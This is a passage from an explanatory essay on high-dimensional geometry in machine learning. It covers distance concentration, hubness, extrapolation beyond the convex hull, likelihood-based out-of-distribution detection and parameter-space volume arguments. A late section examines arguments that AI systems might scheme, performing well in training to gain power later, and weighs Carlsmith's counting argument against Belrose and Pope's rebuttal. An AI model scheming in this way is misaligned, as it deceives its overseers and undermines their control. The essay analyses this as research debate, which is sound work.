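Independent coordinates meet the condition, and so do some strongly correlated ones. Data on a line do not, because extra coordinates stretch all distances by the same factor. Beyer and colleagues ran simulations with a million points. When the points were in a 20-dimensional cube, the farthest was only about four times as far away as the nearest. When the points lay on a flat sheet, this ratio stayed as large as in two dimensions, however many coordinates were used to record them.

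Distances also stay informative when data are clustered. A query inside a cluster is much closer to that cluster than to the others, though the members of its own cluster may all be about equally far away.

For normally distributed data, the relevant dimension is the participation ratio, and the relative spread of distances (their standard deviation divided by their mean) is about 1/√(2 × participation ratio). Salvatore and colleagues report a participation ratio of about 10 for a class of CIFAR-10 photographs, which gives a relative spread of 22 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in the cube.

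### Small differences can still be informative

Even when distances bunch together, a point's nearest neighbour can still indicate its class. Suppose two classes have 3,072 independent, normally distributed coordinates with standard deviation 1, and their means differ by 0.5 in every coordinate. Two points are typically 78.4 apart if they belong to the same class and 83.1 apart if they don't, a difference of 6 per cent. But these distances have a standard deviation of only about 1, so a point's nearest neighbour almost always belongs to the same class. With only three such coordinates, the best possible classifier would be right 67 per cent of the time.

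Now suppose the classes differ by 6 standard deviations in a single coordinate, and the other 3,071 are noise. That coordinate alone would separate the classes almost perfectly, but it adds only about 0.2 to a distance of 78.4, so noise in the irrelevant coordinates often makes a point from the wrong class the nearest neighbour. *How High is ‘High’?* makes the related point that the shape of data can be recovered in many dimensions if the data contain enough meaningful variation.

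Learned embeddings are useful because training makes many of their dimensions relevant. The search systems in the previous section compare vectors with up to 4,096 coordinates, and their worst failures came from what the models had learned. Nearest-neighbour distances in a network's features can also reveal unfamiliar pictures. The usual score for this is the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random familiar picture as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites a nearest-neighbour method by Sun and colleagues that scored above 90 per cent at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers.

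Irrelevant dimensions remain a problem even in a network's learned features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how far pictures lay from the training classes in the features of four ImageNet networks. Keeping only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar pictures, and the best directions for one unfamiliar set worsened detection of others.

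### Points that are everyone's neighbour

High dimensions cause a distinct problem for nearest-neighbour search called hubness, in which a few points, the hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a large share of the others.

With the origin at the centre of the data, the squared distance between a query q and a data point x is ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2q·x. If x lies a little closer to the centre than usual, ‖x‖² is smaller for every query. This hardly matters in a few dimensions, where a query's nearest neighbours are close to it, but in many dimensions no point is really close, so a small difference in ‖x‖² decides which points rank nearest.

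Suppose we draw 10,000 points with 3,072 independent, normally distributed coordinates and list the ten nearest neighbours of each. A point appears in ten lists on average. By a normal approximation, a point at the typical distance from the centre, 55.4, appears in about one list, while a point at 53.3 appears in nearly 400.

Giving all vectors the same length removes this advantage, but vectors close to the mean direction can still become hubs, because a vector's average cosine with all the others depends on its inner product with their mean. Subtracting the mean before normalizing largely prevents this. Developers of music search ran into hubs when a few songs came up as similar to a large part of the catalogue. The geometry correctly predicted this failure, though it is less severe in low-dimensional or clustered data.

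### New inputs lie outside the convex hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) tests the common belief that networks work well because new inputs fall between the training examples. It uses a standard definition in which a model interpolates if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training set, and extrapolates otherwise.

In high dimensions, almost every prediction is extrapolation, in the sense that the new point lies outside the convex hull of the training examples. Suppose the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. In 100 dimensions, a new point lies about 10 from the origin. Along that point's direction, the training examples have a standard deviation of only 1. The largest of a million reaches about 5, and an example would reach 10 only once in about 10²³ draws. A flat cut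 between 5 and 10 therefore separates the new point from all the training examples, so it lies outside their hull.

Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a ball. As the dimension d grows, a new point almost certainly lies outside the convex hull of the training points if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and almost certainly inside if there are more. For d = 100, the threshold is about 10¹³ training points.

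To test learned representations, they took the 512-dimensional features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, kept a random selection of coordinates, and counted the test pictures inside the training set's hull:

| Pictures | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Adding coordinates can only lower these shares, since a point inside the full hull is also inside the hull for any selection of coordinates.

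Low intrinsic dimension does not ensure that new points fall inside the hull of the training data. If the photographs of the vase on its turntable lay on a perfect circle, every new photograph would lie outside the hull of the others, even if its angle fell halfway between two training angles a tenth of a degree apart. Balestriero and colleagues found the same with an artificial one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The chance that a new point falls inside the hull depends instead on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already argued that models must extrapolate when data have high intrinsic dimension. That is compatible with the curve result, because high intrinsic dimension is sufficient for extrapolation but not necessary.

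The turntable also shows why the result is so uninformative about generalization. The hull definition counts both classifying pure static and guessing the view between two known angles as extrapolation, though most people would call the second interpolation. Image networks classify most ordinary test pictures correctly even though practically all of these pictures lie outside the hull, and Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to how well a model generalizes.

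The distance from the training data, and how the right answer changes over that distance, are more useful. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that image classification requires extrapolation, even in a 64-dimensional feature space, but calls its extent "significant yet limited". *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that for certain smooth functions of infinitely many variables, a model can extrapolate stably, with an error that falls as a power of the model's size. In one dimension, stable extrapolation replaces an exponential rate of improvement with a power law. In infinitely many dimensions, the rate is already a power law inside the training distribution, so stable extrapolation worsens it less. These results require strict smoothness conditions that nobody has established for image classification.

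So the convex-hull theorem describes real data well, but the failure that people feared from it doesn't follow.

### More probable than the training data

A generative model learns to produce new examples like those it trained on. Many such models also assign every picture a density, or probability per unit of volume, which researchers usually call its likelihood. An obvious safety check is to reject any picture with low density.

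Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10. A normalizing flow is an invertible function between pictures and random noise, and a picture's log density is the log density of its noise vector plus a correction for how the function stretches volume. Encoding CIFAR-10 test photographs with the trained model took an average of 3.46 bits per coordinate, but encoding SVHN pictures of house numbers took only 2.39. Fewer bits mean a higher density, and over 3,072 coordinates the difference in averages corresponds to a density ratio of about 10⁹⁹⁴.

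Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, also assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10, so the effect was one-way.

A Gaussian model behaves like this too. Suppose the training data have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,072 coordinates, and the unfamiliar data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The unfamiliar points lie closer to the peak of a Gaussian fitted to the training data, so their density under that model is typically about 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher than that of the training points. If the model were fitted to the unfamiliar data instead, the training data would have the lower density. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar explanation for a restricted version of the flow, based on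 the variances of the two image sets.

### The thin-shell explanation

In 3,072 dimensions, a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each dimension has its highest density at the centre, about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a typical sample. Samples almost never fall near the centre, however, because the region around it has so little volume. Nearly all of them lie at a distance of 53 to 58 from it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that pictures of house numbers (SVHN) likewise have high density but lie outside the typical set. The typical set contains the points whose log density is close to the average for the model's own samples. They therefore flagged a batch of pictures if its average log density was too far above or below that of the training set. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the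 test flagged 42 per cent of SVHN batches of two pictures and all batches of ten, with about 1 per cent false alarms. With Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the test failed to detect CIFAR-10 pictures because their log densities were almost the same as those of the faces.

They also tested the shell literally, by measuring how far each picture's noise vector lay from the centre. With the CIFAR-10 model, this caught only 35 per cent of SVHN batches of 25 pictures, and with the Fashion-MNIST model it caught no batches of digits at all. The earlier study had already found that house numbers get noise vectors of slightly lower density than CIFAR-10 photographs, so they don't lie near the Gaussian's centre. In that model the volume correction causes the high density. (A version of Glow with the same correction for every picture also preferred house numbers, so the correction can't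 be the whole explanation.)

The shell explains how an image can have a high density under a model yet never appear among its samples. It doesn't predict which unfamiliar images will have a high density, and the most direct test of the shell explanation mostly failed to detect those images.

### Is the model wrong, or the method?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For a long series of coin tosses with a 75 per cent chance of heads, the typical set contains series with about 75 per cent heads and leaves out the single most probable series, which is all heads. Replacing one of the typical series with the all-heads series gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. The typical set's small size and high probability are therefore no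 reason to call the all-heads series abnormal.

They blame errors in the model instead. The true distribution of animal and vehicle pictures should give pictures of house numbers no probability, but a tiny error in the model is enough to give them a high density. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar pictures and 100 unfamiliar ones. If a model moves slightly more than 0.01 per cent of the probability to the unfamiliar pictures and divides it evenly among them, each becomes more probable than any familiar picture. The model would still produce an unfamiliar picture only about once in 10,000 samples, and its average log-likelihood on familiar pictures would fall by only about 0.0001, so ordinary measures of quality would hardly change.

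Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) argue instead that a failed likelihood test does not show that the model is badly calibrated. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) go further in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, arguing that even a perfect model can fail to detect anomalies because density depends on how we write the data down. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has the same density everywhere, but its square has a much higher density near 0. Values near 0 then look more normal than the rest, although the data have not changed. Zhang and colleagues reply that an input with zero density keeps zero density however the data are written down. This makes the likelihood test reliable only if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap and the model is perfect.

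### High density on a thin surface

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* how such a small error can produce such a large density. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume. If a model concentrates a little probability on a low-dimensional surface, the volume is tiny, so the density is very large.

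Suppose a model spreads nearly all its probability over a region of pictures like its training data, and a second region, containing unfamiliar pictures, is ten times thinner in 100 directions. The second region has 10¹⁰⁰ times less volume. Even if the model assigns it only 10⁻⁹⁰ of the probability, too little for anyone ever to see a sample from it, the density there will be ten billion times higher than in the first region. This also fits the one-way pattern, because simple pictures such as house numbers vary in fewer ways than photographs.

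Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimated the local intrinsic dimension that the model assigns around each picture, and rejected pictures with either a low density or a low dimension. The table gives AUROCs for flows:

| Training set | Unfamiliar set | Density alone | Density and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 7.3% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 39.1% | 65.5% |
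| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.7% |

The improvement on the first two pairs is good evidence that the high-density regions are thin. The scores somewhat overstate detection performance, because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, which a real user could not find without examples of unfamiliar pictures. The CelebA result also leaves much unexplained.

Kamkari and colleagues reject poor model fit as the cause, partly because the model's own samples also get lower densities than unfamiliar pictures. But a model that fits well almost everywhere can still be wrong on a region of negligible probability, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The two accounts are compatible, since training can leave an error on such a region, and the region's thinness then makes the density there high. Kamkari and colleagues explain why the error falls on images of house numbers by citing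 earlier evidence that flows mainly capture local pixel patterns, which many image sets share.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs now

If dimension alone made likelihoods unreliable, they should work better on data with fewer dimensions. Kim and colleagues tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns, and its likelihood had the highest average AUROC of 14 methods, 85.8 per cent. They found that the reversal seen with images was rare, but their definition makes it rare by excluding any case where even one competing method beats the flow by only a tiny margin. They attribute the good results to lower dimension and weaker correlations between columns. The flow also did well on several sets of learned embeddings, scoring 95.3 per cent on embeddings of CIFAR-10. Such embeddings usually have hundreds of coordinates, which suggests that the choice of representation matters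 at least as much as the number of dimensions.

A better density model does not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to an ImageNet network's features, and detection improved steadily as they deliberately made the fit worse. Detection requires the ratio of an input's density under the unfamiliar distribution to its density under the familiar one, and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. Methods based on a classifier's confidence have a similar problem. Across 14 classifiers, with a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar pictures, these methods accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average.

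*SCOPED* (2025) still uses the typical set, as the basis of a detector for diffusion models. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses high dimension to its advantage. It runs a flow backwards to convert a picture into noise. If the picture is familiar, its 3,072 noise coordinates should look like independent draws from one normal distribution, and that many draws are enough to run statistical tests on a single picture. One test checks the shape of the distribution and another looks for correlations between coordinates. A noise vector can have the right length for the thin shell and still fail both tests. The method outperformed the likelihood and typicality tests in the paper's comparisons between image sets.

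Benchmark results in this area need care because image resizing can distort them. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector that separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 99.9 per cent when its developers enlarged the smaller pictures, because it detected the resulting blur. The AUROC was 50.2 per cent when they shrank the larger pictures instead.

Zhang and colleagues proved that for almost any test that reduces an input to one number, some other distribution produces the same distribution of numbers, so the test cannot detect it. For example, we can move every point of an isotropic two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. Each point keeps the same density under the original Gaussian, so a likelihood test cannot tell the line from the original cloud. This failure already occurs in two dimensions, so high dimensionality doesn't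 cause it.

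## Does volume in parameter space predict what training finds?

A network's weights are a single point in a space with thousands to billions of dimensions. People have used the geometry of that space to argue that training won't get stuck, that it will find networks that generalize, or that it will produce AI systems with dangerous goals. Each argument depends on a probability distribution over networks. Theorems about random weights hold exactly before training starts, but these arguments are about the networks that training produces.

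### Are bad minima rare?

Training moves the weights downhill on the loss. It could get stuck at a local minimum, where every small step raises the loss even though much better weights exist elsewhere. The slope is zero in every direction at a minimum, but also at a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. We can distinguish the two using the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. These eigenvalues give the curvature along N perpendicular directions, and some are negative at a saddle point.

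If each eigenvalue's sign were a fair coin toss, all N eigenvalues would be positive with probability 2⁻ᴺ. With 1,000 weights, that is about one in 10³⁰¹, so almost every point of zero slope would be a saddle.

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues brought a more careful version of this argument from physics to neural networks, using random surfaces whose heights are jointly normally distributed. Even on these surfaces, the signs of the curvature in different directions are not independent, because the eigenvalues of a random matrix repel each other. In the standard Gaussian model with two directions, both eigenvalues are positive 15 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if the signs were independent.

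The eigenvalues also aren't equally likely to be positive or negative. Bray and Dean showed in 2007 that the whole set of eigenvalues shifts with the loss. Many are negative at high loss, and all are positive near the lowest possible loss. The theory therefore predicts that local minima much worse than the best one are exponentially rare, but not that good minima are rare.

To test this, Dauphin and colleagues trained a small network with one hidden layer on shrunken MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They then used Newton's method, which can converge to saddles, to search for points of zero slope. As predicted, the share of negative eigenvalues rose steadily with the loss. But the eigenvalues did not follow the random-matrix distribution, and many were zero.

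A ReLU network's loss is always flat along some paths in parameter space, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output. The coin model leaves out this flatness.

The experiment supports the qualitative prediction for one small network, though Newton's method does not sample the flat points at random. Baldi and Hornik had already proved in 1989 that networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity have no bad local minima, using only the structure of the network. Both results help explain why training reaches a low loss, but not which of the many low-loss networks it will reach.

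### Training in a few random directions

If most directions are nearly flat, training may need to control only a few. Chunyuan Li and colleagues tried this in 2018. They picked d random directions through the starting weights and let training adjust only the d distances along them. A network with 199,210 weights reached 90 per cent of its usual performance on MNIST with d = 750. In 2020 Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa by adjusting only 200 numbers, and reached 90 per cent of full performance on a paraphrase-detection task. (The smallest d that works is often called the task's intrinsic dimension, but it is a different quantity from the intrinsic dimension of the data.)

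Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, repeated such runs on image networks with 20,500 to 272,500 weights, using at most 4,096 directions. The chance of reaching a given accuracy jumped from near 0 to near 1 as the number of directions, d, passed a threshold that was a small fraction of the number of weights. Reaching a higher accuracy took more directions, though starting from weights that had been through a few steps of ordinary training reduced the number needed. When the directions came from a complete earlier training run, 20 to 60 were enough for full accuracy, but those directions already contain much of what that run learned.

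A fact about flat subspaces explains why there is a threshold. Two random subspaces through the same point of a D-dimensional space share other points only if their dimensions add up to more than D. In three dimensions, two planes through a point share a line, but a line and a plane usually share only the point. The set of low-loss weights isn't flat, so Larsen and colleagues use Gordon's escape theorem, which puts a measure of width in place of dimension:

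1. Project every low-loss point onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting weights, as stars appear on the sky.
2. Draw a vector of D independent, normally distributed numbers and take its inner product with every projected point. Half the difference between the largest and smallest result, averaged over many draws, is the Gaussian width w.
3. If d is clearly below D − w², a random d-dimensional subspace almost certainly misses the low-loss set.

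For a bowl-shaped loss, w² can be estimated direction by direction. Let R be the distance from the start to the bottom, and r the half-width of the low-loss region in one direction. That direction adds at least roughly r²/(R² + r²) to w², which is close to 1 if the bowl is wide there and close to 0 if it is narrow. The threshold is therefore at most roughly the number of narrow directions. Starting closer to the bottom lowers the threshold, as in the experiments.

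The theorem assumes a random subspace, and the experimenter does draw the subspace at random. But above the threshold, the theory guarantees that the subspace hits the set only if the set is convex on the sphere. A fine grid of isolated points can have nearly the same width as the whole sphere, and a random subspace would still miss every point. Larsen and colleagues didn't measure the width w separately for real networks. They inferred it from the observed threshold, so the theorem explains the threshold without having predicted its value.

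For the simpler case of linear networks, *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) derives a lower bound of 20 directions when the input dimension is 20. Training succeeded with 20 or 21 directions in networks with one, two or three hidden layers, although the first layer alone has 600 weights.

None of this implies that good weights fill much of the space. A line drawn across a sheet of paper has no area, but almost any other line will cross it if it is long enough.

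### Do good solutions fill most of the space?

Large networks can fit even random labels, so some settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly but fail on other data. According to the volume hypothesis, training usually finds settings that generalize instead, simply because they take up most of the volume of all the settings that fit the training data.

The most direct test is guess-and-check, in which a program draws random weights until a network fits every training example, then repeats this to collect a sample. The networks it keeps are typical solutions by volume. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) found that on tasks with few training examples, these networks had about the same test accuracy as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training method.

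*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traces this agreement to a poor choice of starting weights. Its example uses 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, trained networks averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new pictures, and guess-and-check networks averaged 82.8 per cent. Weights that large produce very confident answers, so the loss almost vanishes as soon as the labels are right, and training practically stops. With standard, smaller starting weights, trained networks reached 96.3 per cent. Guess-and-check accuracy did not change, because rescaling a ReLU layer does not change the labels the network predicts.

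Peleg and Hein also started ordinary training from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the training data, but further training improved almost all of them on new images. On these tasks, training moves away from typical solutions towards better ones. Widening the networks improved the results of training but barely changed those of guess-and-check. Adding depth worsened the results of guess-and-check, and often those of training too.

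This method can't go far beyond such small tasks, since a random function matches 32 two-way labels only once in about four billion tries. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got to 600 pictures in ten classes by restricting every weight to +1 or −1, so that volume becomes a count of networks. Their program takes a random walk through the weights and penalizes combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The penalty needed to make all visits equally frequent reveals how many networks have each combination. For the smallest of their three designs, which has 75,958 weights, the most common test accuracy among perfect fits was:

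| Training pictures | MNIST, typical solution | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, typical solution | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent, so typical solutions generalize well without gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues emphasize that the gap between typical and trained solutions mostly shrinks with more data. They suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's result with a study by Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets and often found typical solutions as good as trained ones. I would read the trend more cautiously, because a gap in percentage points has to shrink as both scores approach 100. On MNIST, typical solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as trained networks with 30 training pictures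 and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

Other results leave the question open. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports that typical solutions had much higher test accuracy than trained ones, and that depth helped the typical solutions. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves for a simplified model that guess-and-check generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

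### Why simple solutions are large

There is a good theoretical reason to expect some effect of volume. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider weights drawn uniformly from all those within fixed limits that fit the data. They assume that a small network, of width w and depth d, could explain the data. In outline:

1. Place the small network inside a large one of width W and depth D. The weights into its own neurons must stay close to particular values, but those into the spare neurons can be almost anything, because the small network ignores their output. Only about wWD of the roughly W²D weights are constrained.
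2. If holding one weight close enough costs a factor of q in volume, these good solutions fill at least about q^(−wWD) of the space.
3. A network that is wrong on a share t of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−tn). On average, then, such bad networks that still fit the data fill at most e^(−tn) of the space.
4. The good solutions dominate once tn is well above wWD · ln q.

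The number of examples needed therefore grows with wWD instead of W²D, but it is still large. Even if its unspecified constant is only 1, the general bound is vacuous below about 7 million examples when w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, with inputs the size of an MNIST digit, weights between −1 and 1 and a permitted error of 0.01. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures. Madhow and Wang chose the uniform distribution because it favours no kind of solution, and they don't present it as a model of real training.

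### Measuring the volume around a trained network

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that weights drawn from the distribution used to initialize training would land in the region around a trained network where its predictions barely change. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, this chance was about one in 10^360,000,000. That figure alone doesn't count against the volume hypothesis, which concerns only the relative sizes of good and bad regions.

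The estimate comes from moving away from the trained weights in random directions until the predictions change, which can be very inaccurate in high dimensions. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 3.4 million dimensions, with half its axes of length 10 and half of length 1. Almost every random direction hits the surface at a distance of about 1.4. The volume calculated from that distance is too small by a factor of about 10^1,200,000, because nearly all the volume lies in directions that random sampling practically never finds. Scherlis and Belrose sample the flatter directions more often, which raises the estimates greatly, but they say it is still unclear how accurate these are.

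They also trained an image network to classify its training pictures correctly but misclassify a separate set. This "poisoned" network had a smaller volume than an ordinary one, as the hypothesis predicts. The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because having to get those particular extra pictures wrong is an added constraint that may give the poisoned network a smaller volume than a typical network that generalizes badly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) also points out that small regions can together hold most of the volume if there are enough of them.

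### Do most possible goals lead to scheming?

Some arguments about the goals of future AI systems also rest on what "most" networks would be like. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. A very wide range of long-term goals could motivate this, whereas a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. So there seem to be more ways to end up with a schemer.

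*counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) gives the general form of such arguments, including the condition that we have no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Carlsmith prefers a loose version without exact counts. He argues that if many routes lead to scheming, and we don't know which ones training favours, the possibility deserves substantial weight. His subjective probability of scheming was about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans, aware of its situation and trained with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

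Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalize. (Belrose also co-authored the volume estimates above.) Their example network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answers to those 992 problems and any answers at all to the rest. Almost none of these functions add correctly, yet the trained network generalized. Having more possibilities of one kind doesn't make that kind likely unless we have a reason to treat the possibilities as equally probable.

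That is a decisive objection to counting functions. Commenters on the essay answer that one should count programs or weight settings instead, which makes simple functions count for more. Memorizing 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits and a rule for addition takes far fewer, so this kind of count correctly favours generalization. Madhow and Wang's theorem follows the same logic. The remaining question is which goals such a count favours.

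In a simple model, all programs of a given length are equally likely, and specifying an acceptable goal takes g bits. A schemer's goal doesn't have to be specified, but the reasoning that leads it to behave well in training takes s extra bits. The ratio of schemers to programs with acceptable goals is then 2^(g−s). Nobody knows g or s, and changing either by ten bits changes the ratio about a thousandfold.

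The best argument that s is small is that a very capable AI would already be able to plan and to understand its own training. Training also can't select against a schemer's behaviour while it matches an honest model's. But training rewards the wanted behaviour directly, so g may be small too. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate component that could hold any goal. If it doesn't, there may be no set of possible goals to count. Deception also takes extra computation, which program length doesn't measure.

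Experiments with simple agents can't show which of these positions is right. In a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end, an agent learned to go right instead of learning to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this, although countless stranger goals also fit those games. That counts against the idea that training picks goals blindly. But the argument is about systems capable of scheming, and this agent was far too simple for that.

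The comparison with overfitting weakens the loose version of the argument less than the strict one. It shows that training avoids one numerous kind of failure, and so is biased towards some solutions, but not whether that bias also rules out scheming. The loose version is then an argument from ignorance, and its weight is a matter of judgement. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

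### Has anyone measured the right distribution?

| Argument | Distribution it needs | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bad minima are rare | Points of zero slope that training might meet | Points found by Newton's method in a small network |
| A few random directions are enough | Random subspaces through the starting weights | Success rates under exactly this distribution, but not the width of the low-loss set |
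| Good solutions win by volume | Training picks solutions roughly in proportion to their volume | Typical solutions in small networks, which often differ from trained ones |
| Most goals lead to scheming | Goals of capable AI systems after training | Nothing direct; the published probabilities are subjective |

Researchers can measure the distribution of behaviours that training produces in small networks. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) describes training between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts and counting how often each pattern of answers on a test set appeared. Nobody can train a large language model that many times, so Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. This volume is almost exactly the probability that training produces that behaviour.
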